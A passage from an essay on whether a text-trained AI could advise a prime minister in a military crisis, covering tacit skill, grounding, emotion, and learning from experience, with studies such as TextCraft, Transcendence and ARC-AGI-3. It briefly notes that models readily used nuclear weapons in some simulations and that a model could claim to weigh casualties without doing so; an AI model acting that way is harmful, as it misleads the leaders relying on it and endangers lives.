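Cheng thinks Collins is wrong even about the cyclist. Collins holds that the physics of cycling is known, but people compute too slowly to use it. Cheng argues that skill is hard to write down because each part of it depends on all the others at every moment.

Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic about 2,300 years old. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which varies with how deep the blade has gone. That depth depends on the force he used, which depended on his earlier wrist angle. Cheng concludes that no list of if–then rules, however long, could capture this. Dreyfus had made a similar point about the body and the world, each of which keeps changing what the other does.

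This argument proves less than Cheng claims. Things that interact continuously can still follow rules that are short to write down, as the planets do under Newton's equations. The failure of the expert systems that engineers built also doesn't show that every possible set of rules would fail. Cheng argues more convincingly that a network's weights can hold relationships that nobody could usefully put into sentences. If so, the fact that a skill is tacit doesn't in itself prevent a machine from having it.

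Continuous adjustment matters for how a machine could learn the skill. Each message the general sends changes what the neighbour's officers do, and so what he should send next. An archive contains only the officers' replies to messages that were sent, so a reader cannot learn from it how they would have answered a different one.

### Customer support: copying the best workers

The best field evidence that a model can pick up unstated skill from text comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some agents an assistant built on a GPT language model.

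The model's developers trained it on past chats between agents and customers, each labelled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The model therefore learned from what good agents wrote to customers rather than from their explanations of how they worked. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and they adopted about 38% of them.

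The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This let the researchers compare how agents' work changed once they had the assistant with how it changed over the same period for agents still without it. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing on this measure. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. In the version published in 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly.

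Three findings suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits. Weaker agents changed their wording more than strong ones did, and the two groups' chats became more alike. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before using it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The best agents gained the least, as one would expect if the assistant mostly suggested methods they already used, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis.

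The evidence isn't conclusive. Managers chose who got the assistant first, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. The assistant also improved agents' English and found documents for them, so the 15% gain reflects more than the spread of tacit skill. Most of the gain was in speed, and the share of problems that agents solved hardly rose.

A newer experiment raises another doubt. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some Alibaba support agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Chats became shorter and customers' ratings rose, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Weaker agents again gained most, while customers of the top fifth of agents gave lower ratings and came back more often.

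These agents handled several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. So the top American agents may have failed to gain partly because the assistant interrupted them, not only because it had nothing to teach them. The Alibaba result also suggests that a model may pass on a good manner more easily than skill at diagnosing problems.

Still, the American study is hard to reconcile with a blanket version of premise (2). Companies had stored millions of chats that showed the skill, and a model could learn enough from them to help beginners. Those chats contained nearly everything the agent had to respond to, most showed within an hour whether the problem was solved, and the customers wanted the agents to succeed.

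### TextCraft: passing on a plan

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents a war game built for language models. Each player mines resources, trains an army and tries to destroy the other's command centres on a 32-by-32 grid. On every turn, the model receives a map made of typed characters and lists of the units it can see, and replies with written orders. Both sides move at once, and neither can see far beyond its own units. Among the three basic kinds of infantry, marauders are strong against soldiers, soldiers against strikers, and strikers against marauders.

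Eighteen models played a tournament of 900 games. Each played ten games against each of ten opponents. GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games, Claude Fable 5.1 won 82 and Claude Opus 5 won 76, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, won 4.

The researchers checked whether the weak models were misreading the text. They gave nine of the models, ranked from first place to last, 200 questions about positions from real games, such as how many soldiers they had or which units could hit a certain enemy. All nine scored between 96% and 100%. Haiku scored 97%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly but won only 45 games. More thinking time helped most models, and 14 of the 18 did best at the highest setting tested. Letting models keep notes between turns helped only three.

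Knowing the right rule was not enough either, which fits Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Astra won all 93 games in which it opened with marauders and kept pressing forward. Strikers are the correct counter to marauders, and Fable built them in six of its losses to this opening. Fable also built strikers in its three wins against Astra, but used them better. In one of those wins, it sent them in pairs against single marauders.

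Artiles and colleagues then tried to pass on skill through written advice. Haiku played 48 practice games against four simple scripted opponents. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the games and wrote a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice. The researchers added the handbook to Haiku's instructions for later games without changing Haiku's weights. For comparison, Sol wrote another handbook from the rules of the game alone.

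The test opponent was Claude Sonnet 5, which had come ninth in the tournament and beaten Haiku in all ten of their games. With the handbook written from the rules, Haiku again lost all ten games. Across seven handbooks written from play, some of them by a different teacher using fresh practice games, Haiku won 35 of 70 games.

The handbooks' texts suggest why. The rules-only handbook advised Haiku to expand "only when rich and secure", which is sensible but left Haiku to judge what counted as secure. The handbooks written from play all gave it a definite plan, with six to eight workers, an early barracks and an army of marauders. One warned that players who started the barracks later had repeatedly failed. The researchers tested only one rules-only handbook, so the result may partly reflect how specific the advice was. But a teacher without games to study would have had to guess which specific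 plan to recommend.

What a model learned also depended on its practice opponent. GPT-5.6 Luna, another small model, trained against a scripted opponent that built only soldiers. It learned to respond with marauders and then won 63 of 80 games against a panel of language models. When it trained against an opponent that built only marauders, it learned to mass strikers and won its last twenty practice games, but then won only 23 of 80 against the same panel.

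Against Opus 5, the most adaptive opponent in the handbook tests, the advice mostly failed. Haiku lost all 80 of its games with the handbooks, and Luna won 2 of 80. Haiku began with its usual marauder opening, which Opus defeated, and Haiku found no effective response. Luna's handbook did include some advice on adapting, telling it to choose its units according to what the enemy was building. In a separate set of games on five maps, some of Luna's handbooks won as many as three games in ten against Opus.

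Artiles and colleagues conclude that people can give a model a strategy but not the ability to adapt it. Their results support only the narrower claim that eight short pieces of advice did not convey enough of that ability to beat a strong opponent. Opus is also a better player than Sonnet in general, and the study doesn't separate Opus's adaptability from its other strengths.

Writing can spread a bad plan just as easily. In two-against-two games, Astra and Fable could message each other but won only 6 of 24 against an identical pair that could not. The messaging pair kept agreeing to save for extra command centres while their armies fell behind. When the researchers replayed three of the lost games and edited the messages so that one partner objected to saving, the messaging pair won all three.

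None of this shows that text-trained models cannot adapt. Opus and Astra are text-trained themselves, and whatever ability they have came from training rather than from a handbook. No people played, so the study doesn't show whether a human commander would have adapted better. The result does suggest a limit to what the prime minister can achieve by briefing her adviser. The general could dictate everything he knows about the neighbour, and his advice might help a great deal while the neighbour behaved as it usually does. If the neighbour did something his advice didn't cover, the adviser would have to rely on whatever ability to adapt it already had.

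## Whether strategic judgment needs a body, emotions or personal stakes

Premise (1) covers bodily and lived knowledge as well as tacit knowledge. The chief of the defence staff has carried a pack through mud, felt afraid and lost friends, and the prime minister's AI adviser has done none of these things. People who think this disqualifies the adviser may have any of three claims in mind:

- Concepts need grounding, a link to perception, action or feeling, so a model without a body cannot properly grasp what "exhaustion" means.
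- Good decisions need emotions that the decider feels in the body.
- Serious decisions need a decider who can suffer the result.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a retired general who advises a foreign government has a body and emotions but may have nothing to lose if the advice is bad.

### How much of a concept text can supply

Dreyfus thought that skill needs a body, and many psychologists think that people understand a word such as "flower" partly through what they have seen, smelled and touched. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this understanding a model can learn without such experience. They used about 4,442 English words that people had rated. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Others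 covered how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head.

Four models from 2023 then rated the same words. The researchers had to ask what "human beings" experience, because the models kept replying that they had no body. Because people also disagree with one another, the comparison tested whether a model's ratings matched one person's less closely than another person's ratings did. For the general qualities, 16 of 28 comparisons showed no such gap, compared with 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions.

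Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom write about movement, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having moved. Few writers mention what their torso does when they lift a crate, for example. If the first explanation is right, the gap is in the records, and more detailed records could narrow it.

Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, agreed with people more than their text-only predecessors did, especially on vision and related qualities such as touch. They were also newer, so images may not explain the whole improvement. All six successes on senses and actions came from GPT-4.

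A different test suggests that models can learn more from text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a text-trained model had to name things from descriptions, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers then compared the patterns of numbers inside the model for different concepts. Concepts that people rated as similar tended to have similar patterns (a correlation of 0.78), and the patterns also corresponded fairly closely to activity in people's brains.

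The two results are compatible because one concerns how concepts relate to one another and the other concerns how people experience each one. A model could know that a swamp is more like a bog than like a motorway and still misjudge how much people experience a swamp through their legs. People blind from birth also have concepts of colour much like those of sighted people.

Newer models have a less obvious weakness in how they describe abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated older psychology experiments on 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the models listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Asked about "art", a person might mention awe or a favourite concert. Compared with people, the models gave more words that are only associated with the noun and fewer emotions and inner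 states. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often each appeared for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. A second experiment with other words gave nearly the same result.

But when the models rated nouns directly on qualities such as emotion, morality and touch, the best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. So they could recover much of the grounding when asked about it, but used it less when they answered freely. Larger models were better at rating but not at listing. Versions with only pretraining listed properties somewhat more as people do, which suggests that later training caused part of the gap.

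### Threat, resolve, exhaustion and terrain

These experiments suggest which strategic concepts might give a model trouble, although none of them involved a strategic decision. Threat is probably one of the easier concepts. Part of its meaning is that something is unpleasant, alarming and hard to control, and GPT-4's ratings of such qualities matched a person's as closely as another person's would. The rest of its meaning concerns what an opponent can do, what it wants and whether it would do what it says, all of which depend little on the senses.

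Resolve, the willingness to endure hardship and loss, is harder to judge because it depends on anger, shame, loyalty and other inner states that the newer models mentioned too seldom. Exhaustion is partly a sensation inside the body. GPT-4 came close to people on such sensations, but the other three 2023 models were far off.

Judging terrain depends on knowledge of movement, where the models did worst. A soldier who has climbed a wet slope with a heavy pack knows something about it that a map leaves out. But a commander usually needs to know the consequences, such as how many hours a company will take to cross the ridge in rain, and armies write many of these down. A model advising the commander is more likely to be wrong about something nobody has recorded, such as whether a track is passable this morning. A general in the capital would have to phone someone to find out, and the model could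 use that person's report too.

### Damasio's patients and the card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known argument that good decisions need bodily emotion. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Their intelligence, memory, language and logic remained normal, and they could still use their social knowledge in the laboratory. Yet they planned badly, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and standing. They also showed little emotion in situations where most people would have shown a lot.

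Damasio proposes that the brain links kinds of situation to the bodily states that came with them before. Suppose a prime minister once sent troops to a border and the result was a humiliating retreat. When someone proposes it again, her brain partly recreates the bodily state she was in after the retreat, perhaps as a tightening stomach. This "somatic marker" labels the option as bad before she has worked out its consequences, so she can reason carefully about the few options that remain. Without markers, she would have to compare every option by logic alone, which would be slow, and she might overlook what experience has taught her.

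A somatic marker need not come from the body. In what Damasio calls the "as if body loop", the brain bypasses the body and produces the pattern that a bodily change would have caused. He thinks people may use this route more often than the one through the body. If a quick signal learned from past results can guide decisions without a change in the body, a task-trained model might learn a signal with a similar function.

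Damasio's colleagues tested the hypothesis with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from two of the decks pays $100, but unpredictable penalties lead to an average net loss of $250 for every ten cards. The other two decks pay only $50 a card but yield a net gain of $250 for every ten cards. Players aren't told this, and even those with excellent memories could not keep an exact count of their gains and losses from each deck.

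By about halfway through the game, 44 healthy players had mostly settled on the modest, profitable decks. Six patients kept returning to the costly ones until they had to borrow more money. In a later experiment, electrodes on the skin measured tiny changes in sweating. Healthy players began to sweat more just before choosing from a bad deck, reportedly before they could say that it was bad. The patients sweated normally after a loss but did not begin to sweat more before choosing from a bad deck.

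### What later experiments found

The costly decks look good at first because their large penalties come late, so players have to abandon an early preference. Fellows and Farah reshuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with the same kind of brain damage then did about as well as healthy people. Wright and Rakow (2023) explain in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* that the patients' main difficulty may therefore have been changing their minds.

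Maia and McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and concluded that the players knew enough about the decks to choose well without any unconscious signal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that this study included no patients and did not measure sweating. They also argued that a bodily "stop" signal might help people abandon a bad deck, so difficulty in changing one's mind would not count against the hypothesis.

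Sweating before a choice only weakly predicts success in the game. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the differences in success between players. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was even smaller, and journals had probably published too few of the studies that found no effect.

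Wright and Rakow ran a test closer to a changing domain. Players chose between two machines, one of which won half the time. The other won 70% of the time for 40 turns and then, without warning, 30%. Players changed their choices after the switch but played less well than before. Sweating before a choice did not reliably predict a good one, either in this experiment or in a longer version. Each version had only 36 players, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

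*Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage* (North and O'Carroll, 2001) is the most direct test of whether decisions depend on signals from the body. It found that people with severe spinal injuries, whose brains receive far fewer of these signals, played the Iowa game as well as healthy people. Signals could still have reached the patients' brains through hormones and the vagus nerve, which does not run through the spinal cord.

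One problem is that the hypothesis is vague. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates a general version, that people need bodily states to make any decision, from a more specific one. The general version would rule out a strategist without a body, but the card game gives it little support. Damasio's patients kept their knowledge and intelligence and still made terrible choices, which is a good reason not to infer judgment from a model's exam results. But their cases don't show that every decision-maker needs what they lost.

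### Traders who can feel their heartbeats

Traders often say they rely on gut feelings. Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*. They recruited 18 men at a hedge fund who had a great deal of money at risk and held positions for seconds, minutes or at most a few hours. Each man counted his heartbeats over short intervals without touching his chest or feeling for a pulse, while a sensor recorded the true number.

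The traders averaged 78 out of 100 at counting their own heartbeats, compared with 67 for 48 other men of similar age. Traders who counted more accurately made more money and had lasted longer in the job. Beginners scored about the same as non-traders, while traders with more than eight years' experience averaged 85. One explanation is that traders who are poor at sensing their own bodies tend to fail and leave.

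But 18 people is a very small sample, and the analysis of profits in pounds used only 16 of them. The researchers say they could not establish causation. In a second test, the men judged whether a series of tones was in time with their heartbeats, and their scores predicted neither profit nor survival.

The counting test also has a serious flaw. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* notes that people who know roughly how fast their heart beats can score well without feeling it. Such knowledge may not explain the traders' advantage, since 16 medical students in the comparison group did no better than the others. But *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* reports that people who are good at counting heartbeats also tend to be good at counting things they see, so good traders may just be good at estimating quantities.

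Even if gut feelings help these men, they may be only one way to trade well, since trading algorithms have no heartbeat to sense. The traders also get quick feedback on many decisions, which the prime minister does not.

### Fear as a restraint and as a distortion

According to an old argument about war, leaders fight too readily because other people will die instead of them. A leader whose own family might be killed has a strong reason to look for another way out. An AI adviser has no family and cannot be killed, so it might recommend a dangerous gamble too calmly. Models have readily used nuclear weapons in some simulations, which reinforces this worry.

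There is good evidence that personal stakes affect political decisions. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared the votes of US legislators with draft-age sons and those with daughters of the same age on conscription during the wars of the twentieth century. Because a child's sex is largely a matter of chance, the two groups should otherwise have been much alike. Having a draft-age son reduced support for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points. Average support was about 58%, according to Tufts Now's *How personal interest sways politicians votes* (2024), so the effect was large enough to matter in a close vote.

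This supports the idea that leaders with something to lose are more cautious about putting people in danger, but it doesn't show that they judge better. Support for conscription recovered once a legislator's son was too old for the draft, although the son's age had no bearing on whether the country needed soldiers. Some legislators who voted against conscription while their sons were of draft age may have been correcting a habit of ignoring other families' losses, and others may have been putting their own family's safety ahead of a necessary war, but we can't tell which from the votes alone.

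Fear can also make a leader more dangerous. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed their lives were at stake and still misidentified the airliner. The prime minister's fear of a surprise attack could make a twelve-hour wait seem unbearable. Pride might keep her from sending a private message because it feels like begging, and after two nights without sleep she may misread any reply. She also has personal stakes that her country does not share, such as keeping her job. A model has no job to lose and does not get tired, though it may have learned from human writing to recommend the proud or vengeful response.

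A country needs its prime minister to give enough weight to the deaths a war would cause. Fear can lead her to do this, and training or explicit instructions might lead a model to do it too. But it is harder for other people to know whether the model does. Voters can be fairly sure that the prime minister does not want her own city destroyed. A model could write that it takes casualties seriously even if it didn't, so the best evidence is how it has behaved in earlier cases.

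Some people make a moral version of the argument, that only someone who shares a danger has the right to choose it for others. That is a reason for the prime minister to make the final decision herself, but it doesn't make the adviser's recommendation less accurate.

### Predicting emotions without having them

An adviser can lack an emotion and still predict how it will affect other people. A diplomat with no religious belief can foresee that damage to a shrine will cause riots. Damasio's patients had a different problem, since they kept much of their knowledge of social life but did not use it to guide their own choices. So even if the prime minister's adviser feels no shame, it may be able to warn her that a public accusation would shame the neighbour's generals into escalating.

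Novelists, historians and diplomats often describe what people did when they were humiliated or afraid, so text contains a great deal of evidence about how these emotions affect behaviour. Feeling the emotions oneself can also mislead. A general may assume that a neighbouring country's officers would respond to an insult as he would, although they come from a different army and answer to a different government.

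The finding that models seldom mention inner states unless asked is more worrying here than their lack of a body. Listing properties of nouns is very different from advising on a crisis, but a model with the same habit might compare the two sides' forces and treaty obligations without mentioning that the neighbour's president has just been publicly humiliated. The prime minister can partly guard against this by asking what each person on the other side is probably feeling and how that would change the adviser's forecast.

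## Learning from experience and learning from records of it

A machine might learn things by acting that it could not learn by reading. The chief of the defence staff learned much of what he knows about the neighbour this way, and premise (3) is that a text-trained model can't do the same. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two computer scientists who want machines to learn far more by acting, make the strongest case for it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people is enough to make a model competent at many things, but probably not enough to make it better than people at the most important ones.

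Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the text that could improve a strong model, and that a theorem or technology nobody has thought of yet is not in any text. Human ratings have a similar limit, they say, because a model trained to please a rater cannot learn a strategy that the rater undervalues. They would rather have the model learn from the consequences of its actions. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how good the cake will be, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted.

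Text also contains the mistakes of its time, as in Felin's example of Galileo. People tested their ideas against the world, which led them to stop explaining nature by spirits and later to go beyond Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton expect a model that cannot test ideas this way to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

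The argument is convincing about exceeding human knowledge, but the prime minister would be happy with an adviser as good as the best human one. It also shows only that someone has to act, not that the learner does. Most physicists who know where Newton's mechanics fails learned it from other people's experiments. What a learner loses by reading about an action instead of taking it depends on which part of experience produces the learning.

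### The useful parts of experience

The general's thirty years with the neighbour gave him four things.

- He could choose his own tests. If he wondered whether a new commander would tolerate patrols near the border, he could send one.
- He saw the results, usually within days.
- Events corrected him when he had expected something else, and so did his superiors.
- He kept what he had learned and used it in the next incident.

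Learning from experience can involve choosing tests, seeing their results, being corrected by them and retaining what was learned. A learner can have some of these without the others. A cadet who reads a general's diary sees the results of tests that someone else chose. If she covers the page and guesses what happened next before reading on, she can also correct her guesses against the diary. Pretraining corrects a model in much the same way. A finished model working on a long task can choose tests, see results and correct itself, but it may lose everything it learned when the task ends. Of the four, only choosing the tests strictly requires the learner to act.

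### How a model can outplay the people it copied

A model can learn more from records than any of the people in them knew. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models only on written lists of chess moves from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500, which is about average. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

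The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so they played better than anyone in their training data. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and Malach (2024), in an article also called *Transcendence*, explain the improvement by imagining a beginner who plays in front of an auditorium full of weak players. Everyone shouts a move, and the beginner plays whichever is loudest. Each person blunders now and then, but they seldom all make the same blunder at once, so the majority plays better than any one of them.

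The arithmetic is simple. If k players contributed equally to the records, a model that has learned to predict them perfectly gives each move y in position x the average of their probabilities:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Suppose in some chess position Anna finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise loses her queen, while Boris finds it 40% of the time and otherwise loses a rook. Averaged across the two players, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. A model that picks moves at random with these probabilities is no better than Anna or Boris. But lowering a setting called temperature makes the model favour its most probable output, and at a temperature near zero it plays the best move every time.

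If Boris's mistake is also to lose the queen, the average is 40% for the best move and 60% for losing the queen. The low-temperature model then loses the queen every time, which makes it worse than either player. Choosing the most common move removes errors that differ from person to person, but it repeats a shared error every time if that error is more common than the best move.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model did not improve because its training games lacked variety. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in those games varied less than the moves in weaker players' games. A player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers could measure variety mainly in openings and endgames, because most middlegame positions occur only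 once. They also stress that their models removed errors but did not find moves that human experts could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on what these experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They note that real people often share misconceptions, and a majority vote fails when they do. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because better-informed writers then supply most of the text on each subject.

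Strategy probably meets these conditions less well than chess does. Officers in one army learn from the same manuals and may make the same mistakes, and commentators write about whichever crisis is in the news, whether or not they know the country. Combining records of strategy is more promising. One engineer may have written that the neighbour's satellites all depend on a single ground station, and a local newspaper may have reported a fire there. A model trained on both reports could suggest an innocent explanation for a satellite outage that neither writer had in mind.

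### Actions nobody took

If every government in an archive answered a neighbour's accusation within two hours, the archive has no record of what happens when a government waits twelve. A model or a historian can still estimate the effect of waiting from similar cases, but the estimate depends on their theory of how the neighbour thinks.

This matters less in chess, where the rules determine the position after any move, even one that no one has played. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, as Silver and Sutton note. Diplomacy has no such rules, so somebody has to try an action before anyone can record its result.

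### Causes nobody recorded

Records can also mislead about actions that people took often, if the records omit something that affected both the choice and the result. Suppose the prime minister's adviser has learned from 200 past incidents roughly like the current one. The government waited in half of them and put troops on alert in the other half. The files record what each government did and whether fighting followed, but not the secret intelligence that showed each government whether its opponent was calm or preparing to attack. Governments that knew of an impending attack usually put their troops on alert.

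| Opponent's true state | Fighting after waiting | Fighting after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Preparing to attack | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All incidents, as in the files | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

An alert was safer than waiting, both against a calm opponent and against one preparing to attack. But the adviser sees only the bottom row, where fighting followed 20% of waits and 33% of alerts, and so recommends waiting. Waiting looks safer in that row only because governments mostly waited when their opponent was calm.

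The mistake is easier to see in symbols. Let h be the opponent's true state. The files give

P(fighting | wait) = Σ P(fighting | wait, h) × P(h | wait) = 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 20%

where P(h | wait) is how common each state was among the governments that waited. The prime minister doesn't know the neighbour's state, so she needs to weight each state by how common it was overall, P(h):

Σ P(fighting | wait, h) × P(h) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 35%

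The same calculation for an alert gives 22.5%. So if her situation resembles the average incident, following the files raises her risk of war by more than half.

More files of the same kind would only make the adviser more confident in the wrong answer. Averaging helped the chess models, but it doesn't help here because every file leaves out the same information. If past governments had chosen by coin toss, about half of those in each column would have faced an attack, and the bottom row would have been a fair comparison. A learner that chooses its own actions gets much the same benefit, as long as no fact hidden from it influences the choice.

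The general may be no better off than the adviser. If he spent thirty years watching ministers without seeing their intelligence, he too saw more fighting after alerts. His experience helps if he was in the room and knows what the ministers knew, but then he can tell the adviser. Memoirs and declassified files can also help, since they often show what a government knew at the time. A model that has read about this kind of error might ask for the missing intelligence before recommending anything, which is safer than copying whatever seems to have worked.

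### How language models now get feedback

Premise (3) was close to true of models that had only been pretrained. Developers have since given models feedback on their own actions in at least three ways.

Reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, as with AlphaProof, rewards any attempt that works, including ones that no person would have made.

Another is self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2-7B, a small open model, in six games including Connect Four, Liar's Dice and a simplified form of poker. The model played 1,000 practice games of each. For each move it made in a given situation, the researchers calculated how often it went on to win. They then trained the model to make the moves that led to wins more than half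 the time and to avoid the others.

They also varied the practice opponent. Before training, the model won about 57% of its games against an opponent that moved at random and 5% against a strong search program. It learned less from playing either of them than from playing a copy of itself. Lopsided games ended predictably, so they gave the model fewer different moves to learn from, and hardly any of its moves against the search program led to a win. Games between equals included many good and bad moves. After self-play, the model won about 55% of its games against an April 2024 version of GPT-4, counting a draw as half a win.

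GPT-4 is long out of date and the games are simple, so the result is weak evidence about war. But the small model learned a skill that was neither in its text nor in any expert's explanation. It also avoided the problem in the prime minister's files because it chose its own moves, so a hidden card could affect whether a move won but not which move the model chose.

The third way does not change the model's weights. The model can try something, note the result and use the note in its next attempt. Silver and Sutton count this as learning from experience too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar games this way. It tests a guess about a game's rules with a few moves, then writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can read later. These files resemble TextCraft's handbooks, except that the agent plans its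 own tests and writes its own advice. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without being trained on the games in the test.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 puzzle games that test how well a player learns by acting. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from reading would help as little as possible. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

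A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human benchmark for a level is h actions and the model takes a, it scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap for models that beat the benchmark. A model that takes twice as many actions as the benchmark gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't count.

The foundation gives humans a score of 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The score therefore means that some untrained people can solve each game, though many people fail at some of them.

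In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two newer models, which also scored below 1%. These models often identified what a key did but not how to use it to win. They also treated new games as familiar ones, and GPT-5.5 played one as if it were the arcade game Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same theory and never recovered. A leader who misunderstands why a bluff worked could fail in the same way next time.

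Part of the problem was that the models lost what they had learned. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder gives Sol's new score as 38.3%, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

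GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's other harness, the provider adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, using features built by the model's developer. In another run with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and about half as many on average.

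The difference between the harnesses shows how much it matters what the model keeps. Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even with reasoning effort switched off, but only 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum effort. Its notes were still compact. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording, for example, the turn number and its character's position, direction and inventory.

Newer models have done slightly better. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

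Premise (3) is therefore false as a general claim. The foundation keeps the rules of its test games private, so the models had to discover them by playing. Practice on similar games may have helped, since the foundation suspects that developers had, intentionally or not, trained their models on tasks much like those in its two earlier tests. But a person who has played many puzzle games has the same advantage. The result is weaker evidence about tacit skill than self-play is, because Astra could write most of what it learned down as rules.

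ARC Prize says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful test can show how a key works. The game also waits while the model thinks. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but says nobody knows how robust its ability is. He expects it to do best where someone can check the answers and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

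### Why crises teach so little

The prime minister's crisis is an extremely open-ended task. If she waits and the neighbour attacks, she cannot go back and try an alert instead. Even if there is no attack, she will not learn whether an alert would have ended the crisis sooner or started a war.

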